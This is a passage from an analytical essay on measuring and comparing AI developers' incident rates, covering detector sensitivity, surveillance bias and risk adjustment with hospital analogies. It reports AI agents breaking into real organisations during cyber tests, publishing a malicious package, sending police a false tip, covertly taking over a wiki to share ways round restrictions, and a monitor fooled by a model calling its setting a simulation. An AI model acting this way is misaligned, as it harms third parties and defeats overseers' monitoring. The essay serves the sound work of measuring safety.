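Checking flagged sessions removes false alarms but doesn't reveal missed incidents. People can look for those by reading a random sample of the sessions the detector did not flag, but this works badly when incidents are rare. B's detector misses 3 incidents per million sessions, so a sample of 100,000 would contain a missed incident less than a third of the time.

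A developer can instead plant known incidents and see how many its detector catches, though the result depends on whether the planted cases resemble real ones. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tested OpenAI models as judges of past ChatGPT conversations, using a set with an unusually high share of bad cases. More capable judges found more of the real problems and were better at avoiding false alarms. Better detection helps safety but complicates comparisons over time. If the sensitivity of A's detector rose from 45% to 90%, A's published rate would double from 18 to 36 per million even though its agents behaved as before.

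Scores from such test sets can also mislead. If half the cases in a test were bad, about 99.9% of the flags from a detector like B's, with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, would be correct. Fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct in B's real sessions, where bad cases are much rarer.

Detectors also don't miss incidents at random. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own serious incidents, the ones that read a model's written reasoning caught every incident except the one that worried the company most. In that incident, the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitors took this to mean that there was no real harm. A single sensitivity figure would hide this, since a monitor could catch most incidents and still miss the worst. The same monitor can also be less sensitive to one model's incidents than to another's, if the first model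 more often explains away the evidence.

### Anthropic's search through its own tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. In these tests, known as capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search found three incidents. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic reached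 two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A developer that relied on complaints would probably have counted none of these incidents.

The first search was quick and missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of helper agents. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

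Anthropic's figures support several very different rates:

| Incidents or runs | Denominator | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs in the first search | 21 |
| 6 runs involved in those incidents | 141,006 runs in the first search | 43 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 0.4 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 0.008 |

The first rate is roughly 2,500 times the last, although both come from one company and cover almost the same incidents. The last rate includes the fourth incident, from the overlooked batch, and its denominator is about 3,400 times larger. It is the lowest rate but the least informative, because most of those 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity to attack anyone. Even the first denominator is likely too large, since it should ideally count only runs in which the internet was actually accessible.

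A test by the UK AI Security Institute gives some idea of how high the rate can be when the opportunity is certain. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with its cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 209,000 per million. This figure doesn't belong in the table above, because the test covered one model and "unsanctioned actions" is a looser category than a break-in. But it suggests that 0.008 per million would badly mislead anyone about to run such a test.

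The wide search is still good evidence about what Anthropic had missed. A company that expected to find other serious cases could have stopped at four, but Anthropic searched much further and found none. However, nobody rechecked the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan cleared. The search did find the four known incidents again, but that is only a modest test of it, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

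The result also applied only to incidents as severe as the first four. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder behaviour, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. These cases included the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic took 72 days to find, according to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, so the police were unlikely to complain. Any rate for July that Anthropic published in August would have left out the incident.

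### OpenAI's figures on coding agents

OpenAI published its own figures in March 2026 on the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that an AI monitor had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them from red-teaming. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, the rate of moderate alerts was between 11 and 50 per million runs.

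Comparing these figures with Anthropic's is not meaningful, because the companies counted different things. OpenAI counted alerts, including ones that its staff provoked on purpose, while Anthropic counted confirmed break-ins. The systems were also used differently. OpenAI's agents were doing ordinary programming, while Anthropic's models were taking hacking tests without the usual safeguards. Either company can look better depending on which figures are chosen. OpenAI's zero at the highest level is lower than Anthropic's 21 per million, but Anthropic's 0.008 is lower than OpenAI's 11 to 50.

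The severity levels don't match either. OpenAI meant its highest level for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, so they might not have reached the top of OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's March figures also would not have included a breach like the one at Hugging Face, because it happened in a cybersecurity test rather than in everyday coding.

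We also don't know how much OpenAI's monitor missed, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure this on real traffic. It did say that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, because the share of employee reports that the monitor also caught is an estimate of its sensitivity. But the estimate is unreliable if the reports are few or similar. If there were 20 reports, a monitor that caught only 86% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice, which is probably easy for a monitor to detect too.

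Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, was outside the monitor's coverage, but that could still be tens of thousands of runs. The gap matters more if those runs differ from the rest, and Anthropic's fourth incident came from the sort of batch that a search misses. Outside testers have also found gaps in one developer's monitoring.

### The wiki incident

A developer may find an incident and not tell the public. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a dormant German programming wiki, to trade answers and tips for getting round restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the chronology. The agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May. They made roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A moderator noticed in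 June and began deleting pages, and the agents made backups. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would, and the edits stopped the next day.

The public learned of this on 4 September, when the Nightingale Collective, a group of outside researchers, published a report reconstructed from the wiki's edit history. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. OpenAI explained that it had treated such behaviour as a research matter, to be described in research publications, and the Hugging Face breach as a security incident.

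The visits from OpenAI's network suggest that somebody there knew about the agents by late June, about 75 days before the researchers' report. If so, the failure was mostly in disclosure, not detection. Better monitoring would not have added this incident to OpenAI's public count, because the share disclosed was zero. OpenAI responded by promising its disclosure framework. If that raises the share disclosed, OpenAI's later counts won't be comparable with its earlier ones, let alone with another company's.

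Publicity prompted more searching. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within five days, outside researchers had traced agents that seemed to be OpenAI's to at least 12 more websites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. The known number of affected sites rose steeply that week, though the agents may have done nothing new. Researchers were looking for OpenAI's agents, and nobody had searched the web as hard for traces of its competitors' agents.

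Public databases then distorted the count again. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the wiki incident, *Incident 1668*, while the OECD's incident monitor has at least three. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) wrongly dates the start to 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) wrongly dates it to 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst who counted entries by year could count one event in three different years.

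Google also disclosed an incident late. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May, and that Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it.

### Blood clots and the hospitals that look for them

Hospitals have the same problem, which researchers call surveillance bias. Hospitals that look harder for complications find more of them and so appear worse. The standard example is blood clots after surgery. A clot in the leg or lung can kill, but many clots cause few symptoms, and doctors find those only if they order a scan.

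In *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*, Bilimoria and colleagues (2013) studied older patients who had major operations at nearly 2,800 American hospitals. They sorted the hospitals into four groups by frequency of scanning for clots, from 32 scans per 1,000 patients in the lowest group to 167 in the highest. The rate of clots, adjusted for how ill the patients were, rose with each group, from 5.0 per 1,000 patients in the lowest to 13.5 in the highest.

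The hospitals may well have scanned more partly because their patients really had more clots, perhaps for reasons the adjustment missed. But Bilimoria and colleagues also found that hospitals with better facilities and accreditation gave preventive treatment slightly more often and yet had higher clot rates. It would be odd if better prevention caused clots, so it seems more likely that those hospitals also looked for them more carefully. A patient who used the clot rate to choose a hospital might well have avoided the more careful ones.

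Hospital statisticians can get around unequal detection by comparing deaths, which hospitals rarely overlook. AI analysts mostly lack such a reliably detected outcome. The nearest equivalent is severe harm with an identifiable victim, but Anthropic's incidents show that even the victim of a break-in may not notice it.

### Child-abuse reports and one company's scanner

In the United States, technology companies must report child sexual abuse material that they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI". NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The last two figures look like a 22-fold increase in one year.

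About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that Amazon had detected possible abuse material in its AI training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* examines the first half of the year, when Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports and OpenAI filed the second most, 75,000. According to Amazon, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had scanned files for matches with a database of known images of real victims, using a threshold so loose that it expected many false positives.

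A reader ranking companies by these reports would have ranked Amazon worst by a wide margin. As Pfefferkorn points out, Amazon was trying to keep abuse material out of its models. A company that never scanned its training data would have sent no such reports, and its models might have been worse. Amazon's reports contained no information that the police could act on, though. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's reply that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024.

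Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. But NCMEC's fuller breakdown for 2025 shows a large increase in reports even without Amazon's. Including Amazon, reports rose 22-fold. Without it, the categories NCMEC lists add up to about 330,000 reports, nearly five times the total from all companies in 2024. More than 182,000 of these involved people who possessed such material, generated it, or tried to. That count includes failed attempts, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

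NCMEC's data also allow a rare estimate of detection sensitivity. Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark an individual image or video as AI-generated. From 2023 to 2025 they marked just over 11,000, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. If the staff were right, companies labelled at most about 7% of the AI-generated files they sent in, and less if the staff missed some too. A company that labels carefully could easily look several times worse than one that rarely uses the label.

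A change in the law can affect report counts even more than a change in scanning. The REPORT Act, which Congress passed in 2024, required companies to report child sex trafficking as well. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* records 5,976 trafficking reports in the first half of 2024 and 62,891 in the first half of 2025, and attributes this tenfold increase to the new law. AI companies' reported incident rates could differ by just as much solely because the companies operate under different reporting rules.

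### When a high count is a good sign

Safety specialists in hospitals and aviation often argue that a high reporting rate is a good sign. Staff who expect blame hide their mistakes, and managers can't fix problems they never hear about. On this view, a company with many reported near misses may be safer than a competitor with none, because it notices problems early and learns from them.

The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Until late July, Anthropic had no publicly known break-ins during its tests, even though the earliest of the four incidents dated from January. It searched only because OpenAI had disclosed a breach of its own. The search made Anthropic's record look worse, but it also led the company to fix its test environments and warn the organisations it had harmed. A company in the same position that didn't search would have kept its reputation while its test environments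 stayed connected to the internet.

But a developer can also have a high rate because it has a lot of incidents. If A raised its sensitivity to 90%, it would publish 36 per million against B's 27, and praising A for its openness would be a mistake if it led customers to overlook that A's agents are more dangerous. Treating a high rate as a sign of openness also works much better for near misses than for deaths or large losses, which tend to come to light however secretive a company is. Amazon's million reports show that the number of reports alone is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from them.

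An analyst can learn more by asking who found each incident and how long it took. Anthropic's own staff found the four break-ins, but the earliest went unnoticed for about seven months. The UK AI Security Institute found the incident in its own tests, and outside researchers made the wiki incident public. A company whose problems mostly reach the public through journalists and strangers probably has many more that nobody has reported. This evidence is rough because it leaves out incidents that nobody finds. It can still help the analyst decide whether A's 18 per million reflects safer agents or a monitor that misses more than half of what they do.

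## Adjusting for different users and tasks

Even if A and B found and published every incident, their crude rates would still mostly reflect how much agent work each one does. Risk adjustment is any method that removes the part of a difference that comes from the cases each party handles. An analyst needs each developer's deployment mix to do this, and some developers now publish parts of theirs.

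### How people use ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI called coding a niche activity when it summarised its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*. Rijo (2026) reports similar findings in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, using data that OpenAI released in October 2026 from a sample of a million messages a month. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026, and work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%.

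People use Claude for far more coding. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations from one week in February for the March edition of its Economic Index. On Claude.ai, its chat website, 35% involved tasks typical of computer and mathematical jobs. Anthropic also classed 42% as personal and 12% as coursework, which leaves at most 46% for work.

| | ChatGPT, September 2026 | Claude.ai, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
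| Unit | Single messages | Conversations |
| Work | 32.2% | At most 46% |
| Other purposes | 67.8%, undivided | 42% personal, 12% coursework |
| Coding and related tasks | 4.6% | 35% |
| Left out | Enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex, under-18s | API traffic, including Claude Code |

Coding's reported share of use is nearly eight times as high on Claude.ai as on ChatGPT. The true gap is probably large too, but it can't be measured from these figures. OpenAI counts messages, and its 4.6% for coding could rise or fall if it counted conversations, depending on whether people send more messages when they code. The two companies also categorize use differently. OpenAI's data dictionary gives its classifier only two options, likely part of work or likely not, so a student's essay would normally fall outside work. Anthropic would classify the same essay as coursework. An analyst can merge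 Anthropic's personal and coursework classes to roughly match OpenAI's "not work", but the merged class no longer separates coursework from personal use.

Anthropic's measures of coding also differ from each other. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced, and code and technical work made up about a sixth. This definition probably explains much of the drop. If a programmer asks why a program crashes, for example, the task is coding but Claude produces an explanation. The June edition also covers later months and adds Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, but I doubt that coding's share halved in the meantime.

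The published shares also leave out much of the riskiest use. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the ChatGPT figures likely underrepresent business and technical use because they exclude enterprise accounts and Codex. An analyst who assumed that all use of OpenAI's systems had the same mix as ChatGPT would therefore badly underestimate how many incidents to expect.

Usage shares from different data releases aren't always comparable, even for one company. The 2025 study put non-work use of ChatGPT at more than 70% by June 2025. OpenAI has since enlarged its sample and revised the figures for earlier months, and Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, gives a non-work share of 67.8% for September 2026. Anyone who compared the two figures would conclude that work use had grown slightly, but within the new series it fell by more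 than a third.

The mix of uses also varies by day of the week and time of year. In Anthropic's June edition, personal use rose from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Data on usage and incidents should therefore cover the same period.

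OpenAI and Anthropic have a better common vocabulary for work, because both use O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in their jobs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced data on 165 of O*NET's "intermediate work activities". Anthropic sorts conversations into O*NET's narrower tasks, which O*NET groups into broader activities, so an analyst could add up Anthropic's tasks to match OpenAI's categories. But O*NET only describes jobs, so it has no category for personal conversations, such as a teenager confiding in a chatbot.

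### What a stratum should record

Even a perfect division into work and personal use would make poor strata, because the risk depends more on what the model can do and who is using it. A useful record of a session would include:

- The task. A wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than a wrong answer about a film.
- How much autonomy the user gave the model, since a person who approves each step can stop a bad one.
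- Which tools the model could use. An agent that can only read files can't delete them.
- The user's age and any signs of vulnerability, such as earlier messages about self-harm. Developers often have to guess ages, and a wrong guess puts the session in the wrong stratum.
- The safeguards in force, such as content filters or a step at which the user confirms a purchase.
- Whether the session came through a consumer product, an enterprise account or an API, the interface through which other firms' software calls a model.

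The distinction between API and consumer use matters partly because it affects what a developer can detect. With an API, a developer may see the text going in and out but not who the end user is or what the customer's software did with the answer. Some contracts also prevent the developer from keeping the text. A low incident rate in API use may therefore be very weak evidence that incidents are rare, and combining API and consumer use in one rate would unduly favor whichever developer sold more through its API.

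Autonomy needs its own entry because people can give an AI different amounts of it for the same task. In the January edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) measured how complex tasks were and how much autonomy people gave Claude. The June edition used a scale from 1 to 5, on which sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.37 points more autonomy than chat and Cowork conversations. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more when asking for the same kind of output, and the rest because they asked for different things. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A stratum called "writing blog posts" would combine these different levels of autonomy.

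A language model did this scoring, and another developer's model might score the same sessions differently. To get comparable strata, two developers would have to use the same classifier, or at least test their own classifiers on the same examples.

Privacy rules limit what developers can publish. OpenAI adds random noise to its figures and withholds any cell with a weighted count of 100 or fewer messages. In a sample of a million messages, 100 is 0.01%, the same share of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI estimated in 2025 to show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A stratum that rare could be missing from the public files, although it may be among the most important for safety.

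### Giving both developers the same mix

The invented developers A and B have only two strata, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Direct standardisation applies each developer's stratum rates to one common mix. Together, A and B handled 110 million chats and 90 million agent sessions, so their pooled mix is 55% chats and 45% agent sessions. Their standardised rates per million sessions are:

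A: 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 40 = 19.1

B: 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 30 = 14.05

These are the rates A and B would have if each handled the pooled mix and kept its current rate in each stratum. B's crude rate is about four times A's, but its standardised rate is 26% lower.

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to split a difference between crude rates into a part due to mix and a part due to rates. B's crude rate exceeds A's by 18.4 incidents per million sessions (24.2 − 5.8). At the pooled mix, B's rate is 5.05 lower than A's (14.05 − 19.1 = −5.05), so B's better performance narrows the gap by that amount. B's heavier load of agent work therefore adds 23.45 incidents per million sessions to the gap (18.4 + 5.05).

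B would have a lower adjusted rate than A on any common mix, because its rate is lower in both strata. The choice of mix can change the ranking when each developer has the lower rate in one stratum. If B's chats produced 5 incidents per million instead of 1, B would still have the lower rate on the pooled mix, at 16.25 per million against 19.1 for A. But A would have the lower rate on any mix with less than about 23% agent work. An analyst who picked the mix after seeing the results could therefore choose which developer ranked first. It would be more honest to fix the mix beforehand, or to use the mix of the reader who has to decide, such as a bank that plans to use agents for 90% of its sessions.

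Direct standardisation also gives unstable results when a developer has little use in some stratum. Suppose A had handled only 10,000 agent sessions. If none of them had an incident, A's standardised rate would be 1.1 per million, far below B's. A single incident would raise its agent rate to 100 per million and its standardised rate to 46.1, far above B's.

### Observed and expected incidents

Indirect standardisation avoids this problem by using stratum rates from a reference group. The analyst calculates how many incidents a developer would have had if its sessions had gone wrong at the reference rates, then divides the actual number by this expected number to get the observed-to-expected ratio. A ratio above 1 means the developer had more incidents than expected for its mix of users and tasks.

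Pooling A and B gives reference rates of 200/110 = 1.82 per million for chats and 2,800/90 = 31.1 per million for agent sessions. The expected numbers, using unrounded rates, are:

A: 90 × 1.82 + 10 × 31.1 = 474.7

B: 20 × 1.82 + 80 × 31.1 = 2,525

A third developer, C (not the C that sold email agents), has A's incident rate in each stratum and B's mix of use, so it has 40 incidents in 20 million chats and 3,200 in 80 million agent sessions. The reference rates are unchanged.

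| | Actual incidents | Expected incidents | Ratio | Expected rate per million | Crude rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 580 | 474.7 | 1.22 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| B | 2,420 | 2,525 | 0.96 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| C | 3,240 | 2,525 | 1.28 | 25.3 | 32.4 |

A and C are equally safe at chats and at agent work, yet C has the worse ratio because the ratio weights each type of use by its share of the developer's own expected incidents. For both developers, chats go wrong 1.10 times as often as the reference and agents 1.29 times as often. Chats account for about a third of A's expected incidents, which lowers its ratio to 1.22. They account for just over 1% of C's, so C's ratio is close to the agent figure of 1.29.

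This can even reverse a ranking, which reintroduces the Simpson's paradox that the adjustment was meant to remove. If C's rates fell to 2.5% below A's in both strata, at 1.95 and 39 per million, its ratio would still be 1.25, higher than A's 1.22.

Each ratio compares a developer fairly with the reference, on that developer's mix. Comparing two developers' ratios is strictly fair only if their mixes match, as B's and C's do, or if each developer's performance relative to the reference is the same in every stratum. Direct standardisation doesn't have this problem, and gives A and C the same 19.1, but the ratio is steadier with small numbers. For the version of A with only 10,000 agent sessions, one incident more or less would leave the ratio at about 1.10.

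The reference group matters more for AI than for hospitals because there are so few developers. B accounts for 2,400 of the 2,800 agent incidents behind the pooled rate, so its ratio compares B largely with itself and can't easily move far from 1. Measured against A's rates, B's ratio would be 0.75. An analyst could leave each developer out of its own reference group, but the developers would then be compared against slightly different standards.

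An error in the usage mix distorts the comparison even more. A handful of companies hold the data on real use, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out, and public datasets skew towards casual use. If an outsider relied on such a dataset and put B's agent share at 50% instead of 80%, B's expected incidents would drop to about 1,646 and its ratio would rise to 1.47, making B look worse than A or C.

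### How New York compares heart surgeons

New York State has compared hospitals by their observed and expected deaths since about 1990. In 1988, the state's health commissioner saw figures showing very large differences between hospitals in deaths after heart surgery. Nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to the hospitals and how much to some having sicker patients. In 1989 the state set up a clinical registry to collect details of each patient's condition, and the following year it released hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates.

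Heart patients differ in too many ways to sort into two strata, so New York's statisticians use logistic regression. This is a formula that turns a patient's risk factors, such as age, kidney failure or a weak heart, into a probability of death *p*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* records a risk factor, for instance 1 if the patient has kidney failure and 0 if not. The statisticians choose the *b*s that best fit the records of patients across the state. The odds of death are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each risk factor multiplies them by a fixed amount. Suppose a patient with no risk factors has a 1% chance of dying, or odds of 1 to 99. If kidney failure triples the odds, a patient who has it faces odds of 3 to 99, or a 2.9% chance. If a weak heart doubles the odds, a patient with both conditions has a 5.7% chance.

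Adding up these probabilities over a hospital's patients gives its expected deaths. The final step turns the ratio back into something that looks like a death rate:

risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × statewide death rate

In a hypothetical hospital, 12 of 500 patients died, a crude rate of 2.4%, compared with 2% across the state. If the model predicted 15 deaths based on how ill the patients were, the hospital's risk-adjusted rate is 12/15 × 2% = 1.6%, so it now seems better than average instead of worse. Similarly, multiplying each developer's ratio of observed to expected incidents by their pooled rate of 15 per million would give 18.3 for A and 14.4 for B. These rates look more comparable than they are, because a rate made by indirect standardisation has all the faults of the ratio it is calculated from.

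Deciding which cases to include is much of the work. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) starts from 60,820 procedures and analyzes bypass surgery, valve surgery, the two combined, and catheter-based valve replacement separately, each with its own risk factors. Analysts of AI incidents could similarly fit one statistical model to chats and another to agent sessions, since a factor such as the user's age may matter a lot in one and hardly at all in the other.

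The department left out 149 patients who lived outside the United States because it could not follow them after they went home. The AI equivalent is a customer whose sessions the developer can't see. Counting those sessions as free of incidents would be like assuming the 149 patients survived. The department also dropped nine cases so that each death would be attributed to only one operation.

Since 2006, one program that compares hospitals' surgery results has excluded patients who were in cardiogenic shock before surgery, a condition with very low blood pressure and an extremely high risk of death. A few such patients could dominate a hospital's results if the model misjudged their risk even slightly. Some AI use is similarly extreme, such as the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, where about a fifth of the runs did something that counted as an incident. It makes sense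 to report such tests separately rather than rely on a formula to put them on the same scale as ordinary agent sessions.

New York also follows every patient after surgery, counting deaths that occur in hospital or within 30 days of the operation. Its reporting year runs from December to November, so the department doesn't have to follow patients into the next calendar year before it publishes. AI developers could adopt a similar rule and count, for example, every incident found within 90 days of the session. This would include the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic took 72 days to find.

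### Regression and multilevel models

Comparing AI incident rates requires a method like New York's because the number of strata grows quickly as features are added. Six features with four possible values each make 4,096 strata. A has only 580 incidents, so most strata would have none and their rates would be useless.

Regression avoids this problem by assuming that each feature has the same effect wherever it occurs. If tools multiply the incident rate by 5 and being a minor multiplies it by 2, the model predicts that minors using tools have 10 times the baseline rate, even if few such sessions exist. The analyst then has to estimate only the baseline rate and 18 multipliers, plus one for each developer other than a chosen reference developer. Each developer's multiplier measures how its incident rate compares with the reference developer's after adjusting for the other features. Statisticians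 often use Poisson regression for rare events. It multiplies rates, while logistic regression multiplies odds, but the two give almost the same answer when events are this rare.

Assuming that the developer's effect is the same in every stratum can hide differences between strata. A Poisson regression fitted to A and B, with one multiplier for agent work and one for the developer, puts B's rate about 27% below A's in both strata. B's rate is actually 50% lower in chats and 25% lower in agent sessions. The estimate is close to the agent figure because nearly all the incidents happen in agent sessions, so a customer who wanted only a chatbot would underestimate B's advantage. The analyst can add a term that lets the developer's effect differ between strata, but each added term requires more data.

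Anthropic's March report contains a regression of this kind, though it compares users instead of developers. People who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Differences in tasks explained part of this gap but not most of it. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow tasks, and it was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use. The adjustment for the model is debatable, since experienced users may succeed partly because they have learned to choose the right model for the job.

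**Multilevel models** deal with the unreliable rates of small developers by pulling each developer's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when the developer has less data. In a simple version, the analyst adds the same number to each developer's observed and expected incidents. If that number is 20, a small company with 3 incidents where 1 was expected goes from a ratio of 3 to (3 + 20)/(1 + 20) = 1.10. A's ratio falls only from 1.22 to (580 + 20)/(474.7 + 20) = 1.21.

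The number to add depends on how much developers truly differ. If they are much alike, an extreme result is probably luck and should be pulled strongly toward the average. Hospital statisticians can estimate this variation from dozens or hundreds of hospitals, but five or six AI developers provide little data for such an estimate. The method can also make a dangerous small company look ordinary, since its ratio of 3 becomes 1.10 until more incidents occur. Multilevel models are more useful for comparing customers within a developer, where one badly configured customer may cause hundreds of similar incidents and there are thousands of customers to learn from.

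### What not to adjust for

A model with more factors predicts incidents better, but it doesn't necessarily compare developers more fairly, because adjusting for a developer's own decision can hide that decision's effect. Suppose every developer's agents cause 10 incidents per million sessions when users must confirm each risky step, and 40 per million when they don't have to. When a developer with 10 million sessions stops requiring confirmation, its incidents rise from 100 to 400. If the analyst adjusts for the confirmation requirement, expected incidents also rise from 100 to 400, so the ratio of actual to expected incidents stays at 1. Without that adjustment, and with other developers still requiring confirmation, expected incidents stay at 100 and the ratio rises to 4.

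Before adjusting for a factor, it helps to ask who decided it and when. New York's program aims to judge hospitals and surgeons independently of how ill each patient was before the operation. An analyst can adjust for kidney failure that a patient already had, but adjusting for bleeding caused by a surgeon's mistake would hide the mistake. Session length raises the same problem for AI agents. Long jobs are riskier, but a session may also be long because the agent failed and kept trying to get around an obstacle. The analyst should adjust for the length of the job as the user set it, if anyone can estimate that, rather than the time the agent took.

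The same goes for a user's distress. If someone was already talking about suicide when the conversation began, the developer faced a harder case. If the distress appeared after an hour with the chatbot, it may be part of the harm.

Safeguards are harder to classify when customers control them. An enterprise customer may turn off a confirmation step against the developer's advice. It would be unfair to blame the developer for everything that results, but the developer chose to let customers turn the step off and chose how prominent to make the warning. I would not adjust for a safeguard that the developer removed, and I would show results with and without adjustment where the customer removed it.

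Releasing a risky product is also a decision, and the table of A, B and C lets us judge that decision separately. A developer's crude rate is its expected rate multiplied by its ratio, which for B is 25.3 × 0.96 = 24.2. The expected rate depends only on the kinds of use the developer took on, and the ratio depends on how well it handled them. B took on work more than five times as risky as A's and handled it better than A handled its own. A regulator who thinks B should never have sold agents so widely can therefore criticise B's expected rate of 25.3 without claiming that B's agents are worse than A's.

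The expected rate doesn't show whether the risk was worth taking, because it leaves out the benefits. A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a developer is safe enough. If every company handled conversations with minors badly, the reference rate for minors would be high and they would all look average.

The mix of users is the most contested factor to adjust for, because it depends partly on luck and partly on the developer's choices. Hospitals have had a similar dispute over whether to adjust readmission rates for poverty. Poor patients tend to be readmitted more often, for reasons doctors can't fully control, but adjusting for poverty could excuse hospitals that treat poor patients worse. Since the 2019 fiscal year, Medicare, the US health programme for older people, has compared each hospital's readmissions with those of hospitals serving similar shares of poor patients.

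A hypothetical companion chatbot advertises to teenagers, so minors account for 60% of its sessions, compared with 5% across the industry. The industry's incident rates are 10 per million sessions for adults and 50 for minors, and the chatbot's overall rate is 30. Adjusted for age, its expected rate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34 per million, and the ratio of its actual rate to its expected rate is 0.88. Without the adjustment, the expected rate is the industry average of 12, and the ratio is 2.5. The adjusted ratio is more useful to a parent whose child is going to use some chatbot anyway, and the unadjusted ratio is more useful to a regulator deciding whether the company should be allowed to advertise to teenagers.

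## Checking whether an adjusted difference is real

B's incident rate was 26% below A's after both rates were adjusted to the same mix of chats and agent sessions. A faulty adjustment could explain this gap. For example, A's agent users may ask for riskier work than B's in ways that nobody recorded. The gap could also be due to luck, if A had a bad year and B a good one. These possibilities need separate checks because more data reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix a faulty adjustment.

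### Four methods and one set of hospitals

One way to check an adjustment is to repeat it with another method. Massachusetts did this when it wanted a measure of hospital quality for its public report cards. The state gave four commercial vendors identical records of 2.5 million discharges from its 83 general hospitals, and each vendor used its own formula to predict how many patients would die.

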